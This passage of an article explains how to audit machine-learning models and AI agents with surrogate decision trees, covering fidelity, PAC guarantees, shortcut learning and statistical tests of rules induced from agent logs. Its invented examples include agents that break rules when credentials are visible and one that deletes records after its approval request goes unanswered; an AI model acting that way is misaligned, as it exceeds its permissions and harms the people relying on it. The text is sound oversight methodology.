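Those bytes contained nothing about encryption. The recordings without a VPN began with an extra header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same byte position held different kinds of information in the two groups. The first split used a position that held a code for the communication protocol in one group and part of a computer's hardware address in the other. The network could therefore succeed on this data without learning anything about VPNs.

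A second model used the individual bits of packet headers to detect attacks. The tree that copied its decisions split first on a field whose value depends partly on the sender's operating system and location. In the training data, attacks came from outside the network and harmless traffic from inside, so the model could separate them by origin without recognising an attack.

#### Gender and occupation in language models

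*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) applied surrogate trees to four language models from the BERT and RoBERTa families, which predict missing words. The trees predicted whether a model would fill the blank with "he" or "she" in sentences of the form "[blank] was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer". Five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations made 360 possible sentences.

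The trees split mainly on occupation. Half of the most frequent rules were "if nurse, then she", and most of the others assigned "he" to industrialists, footballers and boxers. An earlier study had found the same bias with a different method of extracting rules.

The paper's main contribution is a guarantee of fidelity based on the size of the sample. It uses the *PAC* framework, short for "probably approximately correct". Let ε be the largest acceptable rate of disagreement, δ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, |H| the number of trees the learner could have returned, and k the number of errors allowed on the sample. The sample needs m inputs, where m is at least k/ε and:

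m ≥ (1/ε) × [ln(|H| (k + 1) ε¹⁻ᵏ / δ) + k] + k

If the tree makes at most k errors on the sample, its fidelity is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Ozaki and colleagues set ε at 20% and δ at 10%. For trees with three splits, they took |H| to be 3²², about 31 billion. With k = 10, the formula gives a sample of 277 sentences. A tree that gets at most 10 of these (3.6%) wrong is therefore guaranteed a fidelity of only 80%. The guarantee is this loose because it has to allow for one of the 31 billion trees fitting the sample by luck. If the same tree made 10 errors on 277 new sentences, an auditor could be 90% confident that its fidelity was above 94%.

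The guarantee also requires a finite number of possible trees and inputs drawn independently from the distribution to which the claim applies. The paper also assumes that one of the possible trees matches the model exactly. This is unlikely for a language model and a very small tree, but the main step of the proof seems to work without that assumption. When no errors are allowed (k = 0), one step of the proof fails and the formula gives slightly too few inputs. For three splits it gives 124, while the textbook bound gives 132, a difference that is harmless at these settings.

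The paper measures fidelity on the same sentences it used to build the trees. Agreement was above 80% for all four models, and trees with 18 splits made no errors. The samples ranged from 124 to 546 sentences, and six of the 16 samples were larger than the complete set of 360. With so few possible sentences, an auditor can query all of them and calculate the exact fidelity, without needing a guarantee. The theorem is more useful when there are too many possible inputs to list.

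### Explaining a safety filter instead of the model

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of imperfect fidelity by explaining an agent's *shield*, which is simpler than the model. The shield blocks any action too likely to break a safety rule. It is a table of the permitted actions in every state. A program computes the table from a mathematical model of the environment, so it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

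They explain the shield in up to three stages:

1. A decision tree classifies each state by risk. In a "safe" state every action is acceptable, in a "critical" state only some are, in a "dangerous" state none are, and in an "unsafe" state the rule is already broken.
2. If the state is critical or dangerous, a second tree shows which actions the shield permits. In a driving example, it permits only braking when an obstacle is less than 5 metres away.
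3. If the user asks why an action is blocked, a diagram shows the most likely ways in which it would lead to a violation, even if the agent took the safest available action at every later step.

The first tree reproduces the shield's risk categories for every state in the environment model (100% fidelity). It does not explain why the agent chooses one permitted action over another, because the agent's policy is still a neural network.

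Rieder and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments: a grid of slippery ice with holes, a motorway, and an aircraft taxiing along a centre line. They measured how understandable the trees were by counting their nodes. In the largest motorway scenario, the shield's table had 232,216 entries and a single tree for it had 555 nodes. Splitting the explanation into stages gave a risk tree with 57 nodes and second-stage trees that averaged 45. In the simplest scenarios, splitting saved few or no nodes.

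A smaller tree is probably easier to read, but the authors did not test this on people and left a user study for future work. The method also needs an environment model from which a program can calculate the risk of each action. This is feasible for a motorway simulation but much harder for an agent that can run any command on a company's servers.

### From fidelity to understanding

Most models have no exact tree small enough to read, so auditors have to rely on an argument that Bastani, Kim and Bastani state explicitly: if the tree approximates the model well enough, the model's problems should show up in the tree. This argument has three premises.

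1. The tree agrees with the model on these inputs.
2. These inputs represent the model's actual use.
3. If the tree and the model agree, they decide for the same reasons.

If all three hold, an auditor who understands the tree understands the model.

#### Agreement

An auditor can directly measure how closely a tree agrees with the model, but must do so for the tree that people will read. For Kitsune, a program that detects unusual network traffic, Jacobs and colleagues measured a fidelity of 0.99 for the full tree and 0.94 for the version cut to three branches. Fidelity for Kitsune was based on how closely the tree's numerical scores followed the program's, while for models that assign labels they used F1, so neither measure is a simple percentage of agreement.

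A single fidelity score also gives every disagreement the same weight, although a few can ruin a controller, as in the cart and pole example. When one decision is rare, a tree can score highly without ever predicting it. Even with high average fidelity, a tree can misrepresent how the model treats a particular group.

#### Representative inputs

Fidelity on a test set is weak evidence of fidelity on kinds of input that the set doesn't contain. Jacobs and colleagues also examined a random forest that detected Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into revealing data from its memory. In the original data, the attackers never closed the connection between messages, which left an obvious trace in the timing. The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection, and the model detected none of them. Even a tree that copied the model perfectly on the original data might not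 have shown how the model would handle these attacks.

The model that relied on packet headers failed in a similar way. Its F1 was 0.999 on the original data and averaged 0.282 on traffic from a university campus.

Generated inputs can reduce this problem by covering situations missing from the log. They can also make it worse by filling the test set with combinations that never occur, because a tree's high fidelity may come from those. The 360 sentences about occupations show only how the models complete one template, and people rarely use a language model to complete that sentence.

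#### The same reasons

A tree can reach the same decisions as a model for different reasons, as the VPN network shows. The network's three-split tree had perfect fidelity. Jacobs and colleagues then changed the three bytes in the VPN recordings to make them look like ordinary traffic. The network would have misclassified all of the VPN recordings if it had followed the tree's rules, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955.

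They then altered longer stretches of each recording:

| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| The three bytes in the tree | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The network could evidently use many clues near the start of the recording, any of which would have been enough. The tree needed only a few of these clues to copy the network's decisions, and the original data could not show that the network was able to use others. The tree correctly showed that the network took a shortcut, but it misidentified the shortcut.

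A feature's absence from a tree is equally weak evidence that the model ignores it. Bastani, Kim and Bastani extracted trees from ten random forests that predicted students' grades on a 20-point scale. Seven trees split on gender, and changing a student's gender moved the corresponding forests' predictions by an average of 0.49 points. The other three trees left gender out, but changing it still moved their forests' predictions by an average of 0.25 points.

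An auditor with only a fixed log can't run tests like these. If two features always occur together in the log, the auditor can't separate their effects on the model's decisions, however high the tree's fidelity.

#### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to the practice of explaining opaque models when their decisions have serious consequences. She argues that explanations added afterwards are often unreliable and can mislead, and that people should use models they can understand from the start. The reasoning behind this objection is that if a readable tree agreed with the model on every input, the company could use the tree and discard the model, while a tree that sometimes disagrees is wrong about the model in places the user may not know.

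Jacobs and colleagues reply that readable models are often impractical in their field because network traffic patterns are too complex for people to design suitable features by hand. They also cite the common view that opaque models are more accurate, but acknowledge that not everyone shares it. Their results weaken this reply, since several of the models they examined got their accuracy from shortcuts that a simple tree could reproduce.

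In the TREPAN results, networks beat C4.5's trees by 3 to 13.5 percentage points, but beat the trees that copied them by only 1.4 to 3. A company could therefore compromise by training an opaque model, copying it as a tree, and using the tree in its place, as VIPER's designers intended. The tree would then make the decisions itself, so nobody would need to infer another model's reasons from it. This has worked for small tables and simple games, but there is little reason to expect a readable tree to replace a language model that writes code.

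An auditor usually has no say in which model the company uses, so Rudin's alternative may not be available. The most convincing reply for an audit is that a surrogate tree can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe the model's reasons. Jacobs and colleagues use each tree to form suspicions, which they then check against the data and the model. One confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a model is untrustworthy, but a model may still be unsound if its tree reveals none.

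## How to test the induced rules

A rule induced from an agent's log is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. Most of the tests need only the log, so an auditor should do those before running the agent again.

### 1. Hold out whole tasks, users and dates

Before growing a tree, the auditor sets aside some runs to test it on. Picking them at random is a mistake, because runs of the same task resemble each other. If every task has three runs and the auditor holds out a random fifth of the log, about 96% of the held-out runs will share a task with at least one run used to grow the tree. A rule that merely recognises certain tasks would pass this test but fail on new tasks.

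Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues split their logs by task, so that all runs of a task fall on the same side of the split. They also use cross-validation, so that each task is used as test data once. This helps when violations are rare, since a single test set would contain very few of them. But each round grows a different tree, so cross-validation tests the method rather than the tree that the auditor will publish.

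Users cause the same problem as tasks, because one customer with unusual settings can account for dozens of runs. Dates matter too, because the company will apply the rules to future runs. The strictest test uses only runs after a cut-off date, from tasks and users that don't appear before it. If that leaves too few violations, the auditor can hold out tasks, users and dates in three separate tests and report the worst result.

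Some rules may also stop holding when a company updates the model behind an agent, because they were learned from the old model's runs. In one collection of runs by agents built on Llama-3 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could partly separate failed from successful runs of the same task, and the AUROC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. In a collection from a Qwen3-Coder agent, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50. Using the second collection's features on the first changed the results by at most 0.035, so the difference in features doesn't explain the gap. However, the agents differed in their frameworks and tasks as well as their models.

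The auditor should record the model version for every run and recheck each induced rule after an update. For example, suppose a rule says that runs with a visible credential have a 15% violation rate. If that rate still held after the update, 19 such runs in a row without a violation would happen less than 5% of the time. Nineteen safe runs are therefore fair evidence that the rate has fallen, though not that it is zero. The new model may also commit new kinds of violations, which the auditor can find only by labelling a fresh sample of runs that the old induced rules don't flag.

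### 2. Put an interval around each leaf

A leaf's violation rate is an estimate, and it is imprecise when the leaf contains few examples. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for leaves from two of the invented logs.

| Leaf | Runs | Violations | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra write access and conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| No extra write access | 7 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 41% |
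| Credential visible | 100 | 15 | 15% | 8.6% to 23.5% |
| No credential visible | 9,900 | 5 | 0.05% | 0.02% to 0.12% |

The first interval starts at 48% because, if the true violation rate were 48%, five runs would all be violations only about 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025). The rule "extra write access and conflicting instructions, so expect a violation" was right on all five logged runs, but the true violation rate could be about one in two.

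If a leaf has n runs and no violations, its true violation rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, 3,000 runs without a violation only show that the rate is below about 0.1%. If the agent made 50,000 such runs a month, that rate would still allow about 50 violations a month.

These intervals assume that the runs are independent. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that roughly 70% of the variation in outcomes lay between agent–task pairs in a collection with 17 models and about three attempts per task. With three runs per pair, the variance of an estimated rate is then 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.7 = 2.4 times what it would be for independent runs, so 100 runs give about as much information as 42 independent ones. The researchers resample whole pairs when they calculate intervals to allow for this.

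#### Why the tree needs a second sample

Intervals are also misleading if they are calculated from the runs that the learner used to choose the split. In the 400-run log, 55% of morning runs and 45% of afternoon runs were violations, by chance. An ordinary 95% interval for that gap is 0.2 to 19.8 percentage points, which excludes the true value of zero. The interval would be valid if the auditor had picked the start time in advance, but the learner picked it because its gap was large, and the calculation doesn't correct for that.

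Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, tested trees that predict a number. They simulated 2,000 datasets at each of three strengths of pattern and calculated ordinary 90% intervals for the average in a region that the tree had chosen. The intervals contained the true average 91% of the time when the pattern was strong, 89% when it was medium and 36% when there was none. Ordinary intervals are therefore least reliable when the rule is false, which is when an auditor most needs a warning.

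An auditor can avoid biased rates by choosing the splits on one set of runs and estimating the rates on another. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, call a tree built this way *honest*. They explain that an ordinary learner tends to put cases with extreme outcomes in the same leaf, so the leaf's average is more extreme than it would be in new data. The second set of runs isn't used to choose the leaves, so its averages don't have this bias, and standard confidence intervals work.

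In simulated experiments, trees estimated how much a treatment helped different groups. Ordinary 90% confidence intervals contained the true effect 74–89% of the time when the trees used the same cases to choose the groups and to estimate the effects, and 89–92% of the time when they used separate cases for each.

Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each job. With their preferred method, trees that used all 1,000 cases for both jobs had 7–24% less squared error than honest trees that used 500 cases for each. Halving the 10,000-run log might leave 8 violations among 50 runs with a visible credential, and the interval would widen to 7–29%.

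*Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) reports that forests of honest trees can predict better than standard ones, despite the complaint that splitting a sample "wastes" half the data. A forest averages many trees, each of which can divide the data differently, so all the data can contribute both to choosing splits and to estimating the values in the leaves. An auditor who publishes a single tree doesn't get that benefit.

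An auditor can test the rules without dividing the log. *Tree-Values* (2021) provides intervals for CART trees with numeric outcomes, and these intervals account for how CART chose its regions. However, Neufeld and colleagues warn that such intervals can be extremely wide when the winning choice barely beat the next one. The method also needs an exact description of how the tree was chosen, which an auditor can't supply after browsing the log, dropping a few columns and trying several depth limits. A separate sample works however informally the auditor arrived at the tree, provided nobody looked at that sample beforehand.

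### 3. Allow for the number of comparisons

An auditor who tests 40 independent, irrelevant features at the 5% level has an 87% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). A tree learner makes many more comparisons, because it scores every feature and threshold at every node and keeps the split with the highest score. The highest of many scores tends to be too high, even if each score is unbiased on its own.

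This single mechanism causes overfitting, a bias towards features with many values, and, sometimes, worse trees from wider searches.

The invented 16-run log is small enough to calculate the effect exactly. Its six violation labels can be distributed among the 16 runs in 8,008 ways. In 91 of them (1.1%), a split on write access gains at least the 0.438 bits it gained in the log. But the learner would have accepted any of the three features, and in 202 of the arrangements (2.5%) at least one of them gains that much. If the table had 37 more columns, all irrelevant, independent and evenly divided, the chance of at least one feature gaining that much would be about 25%. The gain from splitting on write access is the same in each case, but it is weaker evidence for the split when the learner has more features to choose from.

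The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 40 features, each one has to be significant at the 0.125% level instead of 5%. In the 400-run log, a column that divides the runs in half would need a gap of about 16 percentage points, so the 10-point gap for start time would no longer be significant.

The Bonferroni correction is too strict when features overlap, and counting the comparisons behind a whole tree is difficult. Intervals widened with the correction also give an auditor less protection than they seem to. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a contest in which one candidate was truly better than the others. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals for the winner contained its true value in 98% of all datasets, but in only 81% of the datasets where the wrong candidate won.

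#### Shuffling the labels

A label-shuffling test avoids having to count comparisons:

1. Grow a tree on the real log and record its score, such as the entropy it removes.
2. Shuffle the labels among the runs and leave every feature where it is. Any remaining pattern is then due to chance.
3. Grow a tree on the shuffled log by exactly the same procedure, including any selection of features and any pruning, and record its score.
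4. Do this for 999 shuffles.
5. Count the shuffled trees that score at least as high as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000.

The result estimates how often the procedure would find a tree that scores this well in a log with no pattern. The auditor should score the whole tree, not just its first split, because neither flag in the 400-run log would pass a test on its own.

If the auditor shuffles labels across the entire log, violations that were clustered in runs of the same task get scattered, and the tree learned from the real labels looks better than it should. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues shuffle only within each agent–task pair. That works for features that vary between runs of a task, such as whether the agent asked for approval. Shuffling within tasks doesn't change how the labels relate to features that are fixed for each task, so for those the auditor has to swap whole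 sets of labels between tasks.

The study's results include a false, or at least unproven, hit. In one collection, a predictor that saw the first five turns of each run seemed to beat chance within tasks (p = 0.027), but the result was no longer significant after correction for the study's other tests.

Testing the rules on held-out runs considerably reduces the multiple-comparisons problem. If the finished tree has four rules, the auditor makes only four comparisons on those runs, even if the learner made thousands to find the rules.

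### 4. Measure each rule by precision and recall

If 0.2% of runs contain violations, a tree that labels every run safe has 99.8% accuracy. It also has 99.8% fidelity to a monitor that flags 0.2% of runs, so neither number shows whether the rules find any violations.

The auditor can calculate precision and recall at several cut-offs by ranking the leaves. For example, if a further split picks out 20 of the 100 runs with a visible credential, and 12 of those 20 are violations, the precision for that group is 60%.

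| Runs flagged | Violations caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 in the riskiest leaf | 12 | 60% | 60% |
| All 100 with a visible credential | 15 | 15% | 75% |
| All 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 100% |

Plotting precision against recall for these rows gives a *precision-recall curve*. To summarise the curve in one number, *average precision* multiplies each row's precision by the recall it adds:

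0.60 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.002 × 0.25 = 0.383

Without the further split, average precision would be only 0.113. AUROC rises only from 0.871 to 0.873 with the split, because almost all of the comparisons used to calculate it involve the 9,895 safe runs without a visible credential, which the tree already ranked last.

The auditor should also give precision and recall for each rule. The leaves of a tree don't overlap, so the recalls of its rules add up to the recall of the tree, and a reader can see which rule contributes most to it.

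Recall needs a confidence interval as much as precision does. The interval's width depends on the number of violations, so a long log with few violations still gives a wide one. Catching 15 of 20 violations gives a 95% interval of 51% to 91%. If the held-out part has only seven violations and the rules catch five, the interval is 29% to 96%, which is too wide to be much use.

### 5. Regrow the tree on resampled logs

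A rule may do well on held-out data even though several others would have done equally well. To check for this, the auditor draws a new log of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. If tasks have several runs each, the auditor draws whole tasks instead of single runs. The auditor then trains a tree on the new log, repeats the process a few hundred times, and counts how many of the trees contain each rule.

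Resampling the log exposes rules that depend on one run. In the 16-run log, only one run with a violation supports the rule about long runs with extra write access and no conflicting instructions. That run is missing from 36% of resampled logs, so the rule can reappear in at most 64% of them.

The auditor first has to decide when two rules count as the same. A threshold of 52.5 steps in one tree and 49 in another probably reflects the same pattern. For trees that copy a model, *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) separately measures how often each feature is chosen for a split and how widely its threshold varies. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, compare complete trees as sets of paths, so the order of the conditions on a path doesn't matter.

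Bertsimas and Digalakis applied their measure to six medical datasets ranging from 569 to about 36,000 patients. The table shows how often the first split used the most popular feature, across all the trees they trained.

| Dataset | Most common first feature | Share of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Spleen injury | Coma score | 100% |
| Balloon treatment for severe bleeding | Pulse rate | 81% |
| Heart valve replacement | Conduction defect | 63% |
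| Thrombosis | Red blood cell level before surgery | 60% |
| Sarcoma | Tumour grade | 47% |
| Breast cancer | Largest cell perimeter | 39% |

Splits lower in the trees were often less stable. In the breast cancer trees, the most common feature at one second-level split appeared in only 17% of cases. Selecting trees for stability instead of accuracy improved stability by 38% on average but lowered AUROC from 0.80 to 0.76. An auditor might accept that loss if the company plans to regrow the tree every month and staff have to learn the rules.

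#### Features that swap places

Unstable splits often come from correlated features. Suppose one column records whether a credential was visible, another records whether the run opened a settings file, and nearly every run with a visible credential also opened one. The two columns have almost the same gain, so a handful of runs determines which one the tree splits on. After that split, the other column adds almost nothing and is left out of the tree. Each column might appear in about half of the trees learned from resampled logs, although nearly all of those trees use one or the other.

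An auditor who looked at the two counts separately could dismiss both features. *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019) describes this risk for statistical models in general and says that researchers widely ignore it. The auditor can avoid the risk by grouping near-duplicate features and counting how often any member of the group reappears.

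Importance scores don't settle which feature matters either. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance* (2020) shows that when features are correlated, a feature's importance can differ drastically between two trees, even if the underlying pattern is simple. It recommends averaging importance scores over many shallow trees. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It suggests reporting them as tied, which seems right for an audit too.

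*Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) found that single trees always used the two features that a random forest used most and never used the two it used least, but their choice among the other features varied considerably between repetitions. An auditor may well see the same pattern, with one or two stable rules near the top of the tree and varying rules below.

A stable rule can still be inaccurate. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) points out that a tree with one split may choose the same feature every time and still be inaccurate, because the data require three levels. It also found that changes to the training data affected optimised and greedy trees in similar ways, so searching over whole trees did not solve the problem of instability.

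A tree that appears in few of the resampled logs can also be the correct one. Resampling the 400-run log disturbs the exact balance between its two flags. If the table has only the flags and the start time, the tree splits first on one of the flags in roughly one resampled log in five, and it then captures the whole pattern with four leaves and no errors. An auditor who looked only at the most frequent tree would miss that pattern.

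### 6. Rerun the system with one condition changed

If two features vary together in the log, only an experiment can show which one affects the agent's behaviour. The same is true of a feature and a confounder. For example, runs with a visible credential may mostly involve server maintenance, and the agent may break rules during maintenance whether or not it can see a credential.

To test this, the auditor runs each task from that leaf both with and without the credential, in an isolated copy of the company's systems. The auditor keeps the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and starting files the same. The change should be as small as possible. Replacing the password with meaningless text of the same length is safer than deleting the file that holds it, because deletion might make the task impossible. Impossible tasks may themselves provoke violations, as they perhaps did in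 the attack on Hugging Face.

Because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run, comparing one run with the credential to one without it provides little evidence. If the credential causes violations in 15% of runs and removing it stops them, a single pair would show this difference only 15% of the time. With about 50 runs under each condition, the auditor would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If removing the credential only halved the violation rate, the auditor would need about 280 runs under each condition to have the same chance.

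The runs should cover many tasks, since 50 repetitions of one task would show only what happens on that task. The auditor should mix the two conditions in random order, so that a server fault or an unannounced model update affects both. Whoever labels the runs should not know which condition they came from, so the auditor has to mask the password and its replacement in the transcripts.

Some conditions arise only partway through a run. In the sales-report example, the agent asked for approval, got no reply and deleted the records anyway. If the auditor restarted the run, the agent might never ask. It is better to restore the files and transcript to their state just after the request and continue from there many times, half with silence and half with a refusal. The difference in deletion rates shows the effect of the reply.

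Testing a rule with two conditions, such as conflicting instructions and extra write access, requires runs with all four combinations of those conditions. If the auditor only tests removing the conflicting instructions from runs with extra write access, they can't tell whether those instructions would also cause violations without the extra access.

Researchers sometimes use the word "replay" for something weaker. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues draw recorded runs at random and add up their costs and outcomes to compare policies for choosing tasks and stopping runs early. This works because the log already contains everything those policies need, but this kind of replay can't show how an agent would respond to a warning or a change in its permissions. They cite a study by Vasudev and others in which a program predicted failures well from recorded runs but lowered the agent's success rate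 when it could intervene, because it disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

### 7. Give the rules to readers

Rules that pass these tests are still of little use if their readers misunderstand them. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) measured how accurately, quickly and confidently people solved classification problems using decision tables, binary trees and written rules. People were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables. Larger models made people slower and less accurate.

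Piltaver and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about classification trees. The number of leaves, the number of branches per split and the depth of the tree all affected how hard the questions were, but how deep a reader had to go to find the answer mattered most. A large tree with its violation rules near the top may therefore be easier to use than a smaller one with those rules at the bottom.

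Neither experiment involved safety audits, so a small test on the people who will act on the rules is worth running. The auditor can show them 20 rows from the held-out log and ask which ones each rule flags. The auditor should also ask what they would change at the company because of the rule. Someone who reads "long runs fail more often" and proposes a limit on the number of steps has understood the rule's conditions but mistaken a correlation for a cause.
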